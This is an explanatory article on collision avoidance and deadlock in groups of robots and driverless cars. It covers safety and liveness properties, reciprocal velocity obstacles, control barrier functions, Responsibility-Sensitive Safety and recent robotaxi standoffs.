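# Safety and predictability of groups of robots, and the methods for governing their joint behaviour

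## What safety and predictability mean for a group of robots

Warehouse robots, driverless cars and drones are embodied agents, which are machines that sense their surroundings, decide what to do and act in the physical world. More and more of them work in groups, sharing floors, roads or airspace with one another and with people. Robots that are safe individually can still collide, block one another or all stop at once when they work as a group. Research on the safety of robot groups examines why this happens and what designers, operators and lawmakers can do about it.

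*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "embodied AI" only for systems whose learned intelligence runs in a closed loop of perception, reasoning and action. Many robots follow fixed rules and fall outside that definition, but they get in each other's way just as easily, so group safety and predictability matter for both kinds of robots.

Amazon had more than a million robots by October 2026, most of them for transport, according to 具身志 (2026), *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题*. In the storage areas, a low robot drives under a shelf, lifts it and carries it to a workstation, where a worker takes out the goods. One model, Hercules, can carry about 567 kg. A central coordinator assigns the tasks, according to *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025), a paper on forecasting how such fleets move.

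Waymo's driverless taxis share the streets with cyclists, pedestrians, human drivers and other companies' vehicles, and Waymo controls none of them. The company had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Data from the state regulator show that it provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

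Delivery drones can move up or down to avoid each other, but they crowd together where their routes cross and at depots, where many take off and land. Long delays in the air are also dangerous for them because hovering drains their batteries, whereas a warehouse robot can stand still for an hour without harm.

### The basic terms

Joint behaviour is what a group of agents does as a whole, as opposed to what each member does. The requirements on it are either safety properties, which require that something bad, such as a collision, never happens, or liveness properties, which require that something good, such as reaching a destination, eventually happens.

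Both have an exact form. Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, a survey of how robots get through doorways, corridors and crossings, define a collision by the space each robot occupies. If Cᵢ(t) is the space that robot *i* takes up at time *t*, then robots *i* and *j* collide when Cᵢ(t) and Cⱼ(t) overlap. So the group is safe if

Cᵢ(t) ∩ Cⱼ(t) = ∅ for every time *t* and every pair *i* ≠ *j*,

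and it has liveness if, for every robot *i*, there is some time at which *i* is at its goal.

A single violation refutes a safety claim, but no finite amount of watching can refute a liveness claim, because a robot that has stood still for an hour may still move in the next minute. In practice, engineers set a time limit, which requires them to judge how long a wait is acceptable.

Deadlock is a state in which agents wait for one another and none can move on. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Zinage and colleagues, 2023) defines a group as deadlocked if at least one robot that is not yet at its goal has had a control input of zero for longer than a threshold, typically a few seconds. A program can check this easily, but the test is rather broad. It would report a deadlock even if a robot had only paused for five seconds to let another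 one through. It also misses livelock, in which agents keep moving or adjusting but make no progress, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side.

Feng and colleagues use "safety" in a much wider sense, to mean a system's ability to stay controllable, interpretable, recoverable and aligned with human intent under faults, attacks and unexpected conditions. These are reasonable things to want from a robot. A safety property is narrower, but one can prove or refute it.

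Under central control, one planner decides for all the agents. Under decentralised control, each agent chooses its own actions from what it senses or is told. Many real fleets mix the two, with a coordinator assigning the trips and each vehicle doing its own braking. A central planner can settle a conflict by deciding which robot goes first, but the computation it needs grows quickly with the number of robots, and it has no authority over machines that belong to someone else. Decentralised control avoids both problems, but Chandra and colleagues (2023) warn that without some form of cooperation, decentralised robots end up in deadlocks, collisions or jerky movement even when their local sensing is perfect.

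### Why safe members do not make a safe group

Calling a robot safe on its own assumes something about its surroundings, usually that other things stand still or keep moving as they were. Other robots break that assumption. Suppose two driverless cars, one on either side of an empty lane, check the same space in that lane at the same instant. Both correctly find it free, and both move in.

One robot's caution can also burden the rest of the group. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks goods out of shelf compartments, and when it cannot plan a way to reach an item, it sensibly passes the job to a person. 具身志 reported that about 19.4% of requests ended this way. These handovers send shelves on extra trips, which can add to congestion on the floor.

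A robot's preferred paths are the ones it would take if no other robots were present. In the survey by Chandra and colleagues, a social mini-game is an encounter in which every preferred path of one robot overlaps, for more than a moment, with every preferred path of another. Each robot's plan would be free of collisions if it were alone, but any pair of these plans conflicts. At least one robot therefore has to depart from its best plan, and neither plan determines which robot that should be.

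### Two robots at a doorway

Two robots, A and B, cross a room towards the same doorway, A from the left and B from the right. They are the same distance from it and move at the same speed, and the doorway is only wide enough for one. Each has the rule "yield if the other is near", where yielding means standing still. Each robot can go or yield, so there are four joint outcomes.

| | B goes | B yields |
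|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | Collision | A passes, then B |
| **A yields** | B passes, then A | Neither passes |

When the distance between the robots falls below the threshold for "near", both stop. If the threshold is longer than their combined braking distance, they cannot collide, so the safety property holds. But once both have stopped, they remain near each other, so the rule keeps them stopped indefinitely. The rule therefore prevents both of the successful outcomes in the table as well as the collision.

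Small differences between the robots do not help, because A is exactly as near to B as B is to A. A timer does not help much either. If each robot sets off again after waiting five seconds, both start together, detect each other nearby and stop again, which turns the deadlock into a livelock.

Other deterministic rules have this fault too. As long as the robots are in mirror-image positions, have mirror-image sensor readings and run the same deterministic program, they will pick the same action and either collide or come to a standstill. They can pass only if one goes while the other yields, so something has to make them differ. Chandra and colleagues state in the survey that symmetric encounters have several equally good solutions, and that without an explicit way to break the symmetry, the robots can settle into deadlock or oscillation.

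What makes this frustrating is how little it would take. Let each robot have length *l* and be at distance *d* from the doorway. For A to be all the way through by the time B arrives, A must cover *d* + *l* while B covers *d*, so A has to be faster than B by a factor of

1 + *l*/*d*.

The 2023 paper derives this, with a small correction for any difference in starting speed, on the assumption that robots can change speed instantly. For robots one metre long, the speeds must differ by 10% at ten metres from the door, while at one metre, one robot must go twice as fast as the other. People do this routinely, with one slowing down just enough, and early enough, that neither has to stop. Methods for resolving or preventing deadlock between robots are a separate subject.

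The doorway is a simplified case, but published methods have the same weakness. The same paper compares twelve earlier approaches to navigation in tight spaces. Five of them avoid collisions but lack liveness, and none of the twelve combines collision avoidance with unconditional liveness. The team behind the comparison is presenting its own method, which has both, so the criteria are likely to suit that method. Still, the pattern fits what Chandra and colleagues report in the survey, that roboticists frequently observe that most robots end up not moving at all for the sake of safety.

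### Each robot's best action depends on the others

The problem remains even if a robot works out its best action instead of following a fixed rule. Suppose A's penalty is 1 for waiting and 1,000 for a collision. If A estimates that B will go with probability *p*, A's expected penalty is 1,000*p* for going and 1 for waiting, so A should go only if *p* is below one in a thousand.

B can make the same calculation about A. If both allow even a 1% chance that the other will go, both yield, and they are back at the standstill. Suppose instead that A reasons one step further and predicts that B will make this calculation and yield. A then concludes that *p* is practically zero and that it is safe to go. B, being the same kind of machine, reaches the same conclusion, and they collide. A's best action depends on what B will do, which depends on what B expects A to do, and more computing power does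 not remove this circular dependence.

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a stable combination of actions, meaning that no agent can do better by changing its own action alone. The doorway has two equilibria in which each robot picks an action without randomising: A goes and B yields, or B goes and A yields. Either would be fine, but both robots must settle on the same one, and for that they need something outside the calculation, such as a message, a rank or a convention.

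### How fast the joint states multiply

If robots affect one another, a designer has to consider their situations together. One robot on a 10 by 10 grid has 100 possible positions. Two robots have 100 × 100 = 10,000 combinations, and five have 100⁵ = 10 billion. Forbidding robots to share a square only reduces this to about 9 billion (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96).

A robot's state in *DeepFleet* includes its position, its heading, its goal and whether it is carrying something. With 100 positions, four headings, 100 possible goals and two load conditions, each robot on the small grid has 80,000 possible states, and five robots together have about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A computer that checks a million states a second would need under three hours to check 10 billion states, but about 100 billion years to check 3.3 × 10²⁴.

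This is a worst case, because most robots do not interact most of the time. Chandra and colleagues report in their survey that encounters like the one at the doorway typically involve two to four robots. They propose drawing a graph that links any two robots whose best actions depend on each other, then analysing each connected cluster separately. If only two of the five robots on the grid interact, the pair has 10,000 joint positions and the other three robots have 100 each, which makes 10,300 in all.

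The saving depends on knowing which robots will interact. Clusters can also chain together. If meeting robot 1 at one door makes robot 2 late to meet robot 3 at the next, a planner must consider all three robots to get the whole sequence right.

### Three senses of "predictable"

A group is predictable to its designer if the designer can forecast what it will do. Designers can't enumerate everything a group might do, but they may still be able to forecast its behaviour statistically. Amazon Robotics trained four models on records of warehouse traffic, used them to predict the movements of whole fleets 60 seconds ahead, and compared the results with seven days of real operation on seven floors that the models had not seen in training. The most accurate model overall placed robots an average of 8.7 metres from their true paths, even after the best possible alignment in time. Yet its estimate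 of the share of travel time that robots lose because of one another had a relative error of only 3.4%. If the true share were 20%, an error of that size would put the forecast between 19.3% and 20.7%.

So the amount of congestion can be easier to forecast than where the robots causing it will be. But accuracy depends heavily on the model. The weakest of the four, which treated the floor as an image, missed the same congestion figure by 187%. A warehouse also suits forecasting because it has a fixed map, a short list of possible moves and one owner who records everything. Even there, a model that forecasts average delay well may still miss a rare gridlock or collision.

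A designer may be able to predict how a group will behave even when the robots in it cannot predict each other. A robot can detect its neighbour's position and speed, but not its goal, preferred speed or priority unless the neighbour transmits them. The designer of the doorway robots, for example, can predict with certainty that they will stand there for ever, but neither robot can determine which of them should go first.

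Bystanders have less information than the designer or the robots. For example, driverless cars at a crossing might agree by radio on who passes when, then drive through the gaps without slowing down. The designer can forecast the traffic and every car knows what the others will do, but a pedestrian at the kerb cannot tell whether the next car will stop. Chandra and colleagues note in the survey that robots can avoid both collisions and deadlock and still move in ways that annoy the people around them. Some of their measures are relevant here, including how much a robot's speed changes from step to step and how far it strays from its direct path. Low values mean smooth, direct movement, which is probably easier for people to anticipate, but the measures are only a proxy for asking people what they expected.

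### Where governance can act

Governance covers the rules, technical controls, institutions and laws that constrain what a group of agents may do and determine who is responsible for their actions. Much of it can happen before the robots meet. A designer can give each robot a different rank to distinguish any two that meet at a doorway, or train the robots together so that they learn to take turns. The designer can also test the group before releasing it.

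During operation, a monitor can detect when two robots have been waiting for each other too long, and either the monitor or a human supervisor can then send one of them through. Feng and colleagues argue for combining run-time checks with hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands, so that a planning error does not cause an unsafe movement.

All of this is easiest when one organisation controls every robot. If robot A belongs to a hospital and robot B to a parcel company, neither designer can rank the other's robot, so both robots need a shared rule built in, such as a right of way. Technical standards can set such rules across manufacturers, as they already do for contact with people. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside humans, lists limits on the force and pressure that a human body can take.

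Law can make such rules binding on owners who would not adopt them by choice. It can also require operators to report what went wrong, give a regulator the power to take a fleet off the road, and determine who pays when two robots collide even though each worked as designed.

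## Avoiding collisions when each robot decides for itself

A robot that chooses its own movements has to assume something about how its neighbours will move, and the best-known methods for avoiding collisions differ mainly in this assumption. With reciprocal velocity obstacles, each robot assumes that the others run the same program. With control barrier functions, it assumes only that they keep to their share of a common limit. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model for road vehicles, assumes that other drivers brake and accelerate within stated bounds.

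### Reciprocal velocity obstacles

Suppose robot A can measure the position, velocity and shape of robot B. The velocity obstacle of B is the set of velocities for A that would eventually lead to a collision if B kept its current velocity. On a plane where every point stands for a velocity, this set is a cone with its tip at B's velocity. A avoids B by choosing a velocity outside the cone.

A robot that assumes others will hold their course can avoid a robot that does so, but not one making the same calculation. Take two round robots with a radius of 0.5 m and their centres 5 m apart, approaching almost head-on at 1 m/s each. To miss each other, they need to change their relative velocity by about 0.4 m/s, mostly sideways. If each assumes that the other will hold its course, each swerves by 0.4 m/s, and together they make twice the change needed. In the next cycle, each robot finds its original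 course free again, because the other's swerve is enough by itself. Both return to their original courses and are again about to collide. Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha point out in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* that robots can keep switching like this even if they agreed from the start on which side to pass.

Their solution is for each robot to take half of the correction. A's new velocity is the average of its current velocity and one that lies outside B's velocity obstacle. If v_A is A's current velocity and v′ a candidate for the new one, the reciprocal velocity obstacle is the set of all v′ for which

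2v′ − v_A lies in the velocity obstacle of B.

This is the same cone, moved so that its tip is at the average of the two robots' velocities. In the example, each robot now swerves by 0.2 m/s, which adds up to the 0.4 m/s they need. They also have no reason to swerve back, because if A changes its velocity by *u* and B by −*u*, the average stays the same, so the cone doesn't move and still contains A's old velocity.

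The two halves add up to a full correction only if both robots pass on the same side. Van den Berg and colleagues prove that they will if each picks the permitted velocity closest to its current one, because if *u* is a smallest correction for A, then −*u* is a smallest correction for B. On an exactly head-on course, the smallest corrections to the left and to the right are equally small, so the robots also need a convention such as "steer right".

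With many robots, each one repeats the following steps several times a second:

1. It works out its preferred velocity, which points at its goal.
2. It combines the reciprocal velocity obstacles of all nearby robots with the ordinary velocity obstacles of things that do not react, such as walls.
3. Among the velocities that it can reach within its speed and acceleration limits, it picks the one outside all these cones that is closest to its preferred velocity.
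4. If the cones cover every velocity it can reach, it picks the one with the lowest penalty *w*/*t* + *d*, where *t* is the time until the collision, *d* is the distance from the preferred velocity and *w* sets how cautious the robot is.

The fourth step gives up the guarantee because the robot picks a velocity that it predicts will lead to a collision unless it changes velocity later. The third step also departs slightly from the proof, which covers pairs of robots that stay close to their current velocity rather than their preferred one.

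The method still did well in simulation. Twelve agents that started on a circle and swapped sides moved smoothly and without collisions, whereas the ordinary velocity obstacle produced chaotic, oscillating paths. Four groups of 25 agents met in narrow passages and all eventually got through. A computer with a 1.66 GHz processor could update 1,000 agents more than ten times a second, and four would have been enough for real time. But these agents knew each other's exact positions, and those on the circle had no limit on their acceleration. Agents could also get stuck inside a U-shaped obstacle, because the method chooses only the next velocity and does not plan a route. *The Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle*, by Snape, van den Berg and colleagues, later adapted the idea for mobile robots that sense their own surroundings and do not communicate.

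### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, *h*, is a number computed from the state of the system that is non-negative when the state is safe. For two robots at positions p₁ and p₂ that must stay at least a distance *D* apart, a simple choice is

*h* = |p₁ − p₂|² − *D*².

Engineers usually write such a function by hand, as here, though it is also possible to learn one from data.

Checking that *h* is still positive is not enough, because by the time it reaches zero it may be too late to stop. The method therefore limits how fast *h* may fall:

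d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*,

where *γ* is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far apart, the robots may approach quickly. As *h* shrinks, so does the speed at which it may fall, and at *h* = 0 it may not fall at all. A quantity that obeys this condition stays at or above *h*(0)e^(−*γt*), so it never becomes negative if it starts out positive.

Consider two point robots that can set their velocity directly and meet head-on. If they are a distance *r* apart and the gap between them closes at speed *c*, then d*h*/d*t* = −2*rc*, and the condition becomes

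*c* ≤ *γ*(*r*² − *D*²) / (2*r*).

With *D* = 1 m and *γ* = 1 per second, this gives the following limits.

| Distance between robots | Permitted closing speed | Each robot's half |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1.875 m/s | 0.94 m/s |
| 3 m | 1.33 m/s | 0.67 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.75 m/s | 0.375 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.42 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 |

The robots still need to get somewhere, so the method starts from the velocities û₁ and û₂ that they want and looks for the nearest safe ones. It chooses u₁ and u₂ to minimise

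|u₁ − û₁|² + |u₂ − û₂|²

subject to 2(p₁ − p₂)·(u₁ − u₂) ≥ −*γh*.

This is a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. A computer can solve it fast enough to do so at every control step. If both robots want to travel at 1 m/s, they keep that speed until they are 4.24 m apart and then slow down. When they are 2 m apart, each is moving at 0.375 m/s.

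A safety filter changes a proposed action only as much as needed to keep the system safe. It works the same way whether the action comes from a simple program, a neural network or a person with a joystick. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory that relies on this. Researchers elsewhere run their own code on its robots, and barrier functions change the robots' commands only when a collision is imminent. In one demonstration, ten small robots swapped places with the filter switched on.

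The quadratic programme above needs one computer that knows both robots' goals. To avoid this, the robots can split the constraint. Robot 1 ensures that 2(p₁ − p₂)·u₁ ≥ −*γh*/2, and robot 2 ensures that −2(p₁ − p₂)·u₂ ≥ −*γh*/2. Adding the two inequalities gives the original constraint. Each robot can then solve its own small programme without knowing the other's goal, as long as the other satisfies its half of the constraint.

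Like the yielding rule at the doorway, the filter can end in deadlock. In an exactly head-on meeting, the smallest change to each robot's velocity is to slow down without swerving, so these two robots end up practically motionless about a metre apart.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Cars from different makers, and cars with human drivers, do not share a program or a filter. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the legal duty of care, the duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others, and turn it into formulas. Their model rests on five rules:

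- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, you must.

The team, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, promises that a car will never cause an accident, but not that it will never be in one. A car on a motorway with other vehicles in front, behind and on both sides cannot stop all of them from hitting it, and could avoid such situations only by staying parked.

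For the first rule, the model asks how much room the rear car needs in the worst reasonable case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car takes some time to respond, and may even be accelerating during that time, before it brakes at a rate that it can be relied on to reach. If v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the response time, *a* is the highest acceleration during the response, b_min is the gentlest braking the rear car may use and b_max is the hardest braking it expects from the front car, the minimum distance is

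d_min = v_r*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (v_r + *aρ*)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while responding, the third is its braking distance and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

Consider two cars travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), where the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The terms are then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, which give a gap of about 40 m, or two seconds. Most of this comes from the difference between the two braking rates. If the rear car could also guarantee 8 m/s², it would need only about 13 m.

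When the gap falls below d_min, the situation counts as dangerous and the rear car has to respond properly, by braking at b_min or harder after its response time. The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction. Each dangerous period starts from a gap that was still just large enough, and d_min is defined so that a proper response ends the period, or stops the rear car, before the cars touch. The rear car can then move again only once the gap is safe, so the same argument covers the next dangerous period. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the model for movement along the road in KeYmaera X, software for checking proofs about systems that combine decisions with continuous motion, and proves that no collisions occur in that case.

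Sideways movement works similarly. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the right response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars driving side by side are already too close lengthwise, so if they drift together, they have to stop drifting. Cars in the same lane are already too close sideways, so if the one behind gets too close to the one ahead, it has to brake.

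Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car on a road with parallel lanes responds properly, there are no collisions. They also point out a trade-off between safety and traffic flow. If the rear car assumed that the car in front could stop instantly, it would need a gap of 65 m at 20 m/s, which is too long for traffic to flow normally. They therefore want regulators to set the parameters, because these determine what drivers may assume about one another. Other researchers formalise traffic law more broadly.

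### Robots that cannot brake in time

Unlike the point robots in the table, real robots have momentum and can't change speed at will. Suppose two robots are heading straight toward each other, each moving at 1 m/s. If they can slow down by only 0.25 m/s every second, each needs 2 m to stop. The filter begins to act when they are 4.24 m apart. Even if both brake as hard as they can from that moment, they end up 24 cm apart, less than the required 1 m.

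Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, prevent this by building the braking limits into *h*. If robots 1 and 2 can accelerate or brake at up to *a*₁ and *a*₂, they use

*h* = √(2(*a*₁ + *a*₂)(*r* − *D*)) − *c*,

where *c* is again the closing speed. The square root is the highest closing speed from which the two robots can still stop in time if both brake fully. For the slow-braking robots above, a closing speed of 2 m/s is safe only at 5 m or more, so the filter has to step in earlier than that.

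Even then, there may be moments when no permitted braking satisfies the constraint. A common workaround is a slack variable, an extra term that lets the controller break a constraint in return for a penalty. The programme then always has a solution, but Zinage and Bakolas (2025), in *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, object that the solution may no longer be safe. They combine the safety requirement, the robot's task and its physical limits in a single function, and prove that the programme has a solution whenever such a function exists. They tested this in numerical simulations.

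Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, prove that no penalty on the slack, however high, makes it harmless when robots cross paths in narrow corridors, because part of the shortfall comes from the robots' limited braking. They calculate an upper limit on the shortfall and add a margin to the safety distance to cover it. Their central controller needs every robot's state, but the braking limit applies equally to robots that decide for themselves.

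Responsibility-Sensitive Safety includes braking limits in its formula, so the following distance it calculates can be unsafe if those limits are wrong. If the formula assumes the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² but it brakes at 10, the rear car needs a gap of 45 m, not 40. On a wet road that halves both braking rates, it needs about 70 m, so a car that has not detected the wet road follows 30 m too close.

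### Constraints that conflict

A robot with several neighbours has a constraint for each of them. The idealised robots that set their velocity directly can satisfy every constraint at once by standing still. A robot with momentum cannot stop instantly, so its constraints can conflict. For example, in a single file of three robots, the middle one may be catching up with a slow robot in front while a fast one closes in from behind. Its share of avoiding the robot in front requires it to brake, and its share of avoiding the robot behind requires it to speed up. It cannot do both, so its quadratic programme has no solution.

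Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen in crowded situations. Their barrier function pulls the robots back towards safety after a violation, but they concede that this is not good enough for some systems.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety avoids the conflict in the single-file example by giving the whole duty to the car behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that if the front car also had to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, its duties could contradict each other. Without that duty, each neighbour only sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration along its lane, and the car can satisfy them all by obeying the lowest. This no longer works where roads cross or merge, because a car may have to stay on its own line because of one neighbour and follow the curve of another lane because of a second. The model therefore needs rules about which route has priority.

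Robots that share responsibility cannot avoid conflicts so easily, but they can find out which constraints cause them. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) describes a search for a weighting of the constraints under which their combined demand exceeds the most that all the robots' motors can deliver. If there is one, no safe action exists at that moment, and the constraints with non-zero weights are the ones in conflict. Otherwise, a safe action exists.

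This distinguishes problems that look the same from outside. In the standard construction, changing *γ* alters the demand but not the supply. In some states, stronger motors do not help either, because the robots cannot push in the direction that would resolve the conflict. In 52 cases where the filter had no solution, the method identified an interaction to relax, and relaxing it restored a solution 94% of the time. However, the method only describes the present moment, so a robot with a safe action now may have none a second later.

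### Robots of unequal ability

Splitting the work of avoiding a collision equally makes sense for identical robots. But if one robot is a heavy cart and the other a nimble courier, the cart may be unable to do its half, even though the two could easily avoid each other with an unequal split.

Wang and colleagues divide each constraint between robots in proportion to their acceleration limits. They tested this in a laboratory with three Khepera robots, each 13 cm across with a limit of 2 m/s², and one Magellan robot, 41 cm across with a limit of 0.5 m/s². A Khepera therefore took 80% of the constraint when it met the Magellan. All four robots had to swap places across a rectangle. The small robots turned aside while the large one kept going, and all of them reached their goals. A simulation with six robots of two sizes had the same outcome.

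A robot that does not know how agile its neighbour is can start with the lowest plausible value and raise its estimate only when it sees the neighbour accelerate harder than that. Wang and colleagues prove that the robots remain safe as long as neither overestimates the other's agility. They also prove that robots can use different values of *γ*. A robot with a higher *γ* keeps to its course for longer and the other goes around it, so a designer could give an ambulance priority by assigning it a higher *γ*.

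Besides differing in acceleration, some robots can move in any direction, while others have to steer like a car or cannot reverse. In *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate how much each robot, given its current position, can contribute to moving the two apart. Suppose avoiding a collision takes 10 units of effort, and robot 1 can supply at most 9 and robot 2 at most 3. Robot 2 cannot supply half, so robot 1 has to supply between 70% and 90% of the effort. Within that range, the method gives a larger share to the robot that can more easily return to its intended motion afterwards.

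The team simulated groups of 10, 20 and 30 robots of five types, with random starts and goals in an area of 11 by 11 metres, and ran 50 trials for each group size. With 10 robots, 97.4% reached their goals, and with 30 robots, 89.6% did. In the trials with 30 robots, two robots came closer than their safety distance an average of 5.1 times per trial. That distance includes a margin around each robot, so not all of these violations were collisions. The same navigation program without a filter got 87.1% of the robots to their goals but had 59.7 violations per trial. With a filter that treated all the robots as if they could move in any direction, only 29.9% arrived, and there were 25.2 violations per trial.

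The method's safety proof holds only while every robot's programme has a solution, so the violations do not contradict it. When there is no solution, the robot brakes as hard as it can. With 30 robots and an equal split, robots had no solution in 3.48% of their control steps. Sharing the work by ability reduced this to 1.92%. Nearly all of the gain went to the least manoeuvrable robots. The rate fell from 13.47% to 6.62% for robots that could only drive forwards, but hardly changed for those that could move in any direction. The team also ran the method on five real robots, each set up to move like one of the five types, at up to 0.3 m/s. This shows that it works on hardware, but five slow robots are a much easier test than 30.

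Sah and Keshavan choose the shares that leave the most constrained robot with the largest possible margin, rather than setting them by a fixed formula. In 320 paired simulations, this reduced the proportion of control steps without a solution from roughly 50% to 6.2%. Runs with a safety violation fell from 118 out of 160 to 24 out of 160, so 15% were still unsafe. Finding the best split also requires information about all the robots involved, which is harder to get when they belong to different owners.

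### Errors in sensing

All three methods use positions and speeds that a robot has to measure. If each of two robots can misjudge its own position by 10 cm, the distance they calculate may be 20 cm too large. The simplest remedy is to increase *D* from 1 m to 1.2 m, which reduces the permitted closing speed at 2 m from 0.75 to 0.64 m/s. Larger margins reduce speed further and may make a doorway that was wide enough impassable. When errors have no firm upper limit, no margin can cover all of them, so a method can guarantee only a minimum probability of avoiding collisions, as in *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019).

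Experiments can hide this problem. In their test, Wang and colleagues tracked the robots' positions with a motion-capture system, which warehouses and streets do not normally have.

A delay in sensing has the same effect as an error in distance. In the example with two cars at 20 m/s, if the rear car responds half a second later, the minimum distance rises from 40 m to about 56 m. If the car does not detect the vehicle in front at all, it never applies the formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore separate planning errors, which their proof rules out, from sensing errors, which they want to make rare by having at least two independent systems detect every object. If each system misses something once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both would miss something at the same time far less often. Fog or glare that affects both systems at once would undo much of this benefit.

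### Neighbours that do not do their share

The methods differ most when a neighbour fails to cooperate. With reciprocal velocity obstacles, robot A makes half of the necessary swerve and relies on B for the rest. If B holds its course, A makes only half of the remaining correction in each later cycle, so it always falls a little short, and the swerve it still needs grows as the two get closer. A can avoid this by making the whole swerve itself, but only if it knows that B will not react. In one of the simulations by van den Berg and colleagues, eleven agents crossed a street safely in front of or behind a moving car because they were programmed to assume that the car would not avoid them.

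People are harder to classify. Most pedestrians step aside for a robot, but one who is reading a phone may not. Suppose such a person walks at 1.4 m/s towards a robot that uses the barrier function from the table. At 2 m, the gap may close at no more than 0.75 m/s. The robot slows to its half of that limit, 0.375 m/s, but the gap is still closing at almost 1.8 m/s. At 1 m, the robot stops and the person keeps walking. At 0.9 m, the robot begins to back away at about 5 cm per second. To satisfy the constraint without the person's help, it would have had to back away at 0.65 m/s when the person was still 2 m away.

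The fifth rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety covers neighbouring cars that break the other rules. When a car's neighbour keeps moving into its lane, the car must predict where the neighbour will go if it continues on its current course, then brake or steer out of the way if it can do so without violating its duties to anyone else. If no such manoeuvre exists, the cars collide and the other driver is responsible under the model, which may settle blame but does not protect the people in either car.

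A robot can also take full responsibility for avoiding collisions by treating every neighbour as an obstacle that might move in the worst possible way. Kim and colleagues tested a filter that does this, using the same navigation program as their own method. It had few violations, but only 33.4% of the robots reached their goals in groups of 10, 3.9% in groups of 20 and 1.0% in groups of 30. Most of the others froze on the way.

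## Deadlock: when safe robots stop one another

A video that spread in October 2026 shows driverless taxis from three companies blocking one another on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with cars parked on both sides. A white Waymo Jaguar and a box-shaped Zoox, from Amazon's robotaxi company, have met head-on, and a Tesla Cybercab is stuck with them. According to 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), the person who filmed it said the Waymo kept edging forward, while the Cybercab reversed to make room, then moved up again without getting through.

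Neither 凤凰网 nor Herger (2026), whose blog post *First Robotaxi Triell* includes the video, mentions how long the standoff lasted, how it ended or whether anyone helped remotely, and neither quotes the companies. 凤凰网 blames separate algorithms that cannot negotiate right of way with one another. Herger points out that the cars learned to cope with human drivers and are now meeting other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way from people. Either explanation could be right, but the video can't confirm it because it shows only the outside of the three cars.

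Cars from a single company get stuck too. On 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. Two appeared to have hit each other, and the third had stopped in front of them, according to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds* reported that the street cleared only after a Waymo employee arrived. Another standoff, in Austin in early November 2026, seems to have started with a driving error. A passenger in a Cybercab said that a Waymo had turned into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with it just as a second Waymo came up behind (Alvarez, 2026, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*).

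凤凰网 calls the October encounter a deadlock. If the filmer's account is right, it was partly a livelock, because the Cybercab kept moving without making progress. The causes are much clearer in simpler settings, where researchers know exactly what program each robot runs.

### Why the smallest safe change is to stop

A barrier-function filter limits only how fast two robots approach each other along the line between them. When robots meet head-on, slowing down satisfies that limit but swerving sideways doesn't help, which is why the two robots in the earlier example ended up almost motionless.

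Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, prove that two robots facing each other, each with its goal on the same line beyond the other's starting point, always end up in deadlock. This holds for any distances and desired speeds, not only those in the example. The proof assumes that each robot sets its velocity directly, heads for its goal at a speed proportional to the remaining distance, and solves its own quadratic programme.

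One might expect a more aggressive robot to push through, but it only brakes earlier. With a safety distance *D* of 1 m and *γ* = 1 per second, a robot that prefers 2 m/s starts to slow down when the other is 8.1 m away, and one that prefers 1 m/s at 4.24 m. From then on the filter limits both, and the distance *r* between them follows

*r*² − *D*² = *C*e^(−*γt*),

where *C* is the value of *r*² − *D*² when the second robot starts to brake. Five seconds later they are 1.06 m apart, and after ten seconds they are within half a millimetre of the limit. Strictly speaking, they never stop completely, so a program that looks for deadlocks has to treat very slow movement as a standstill.

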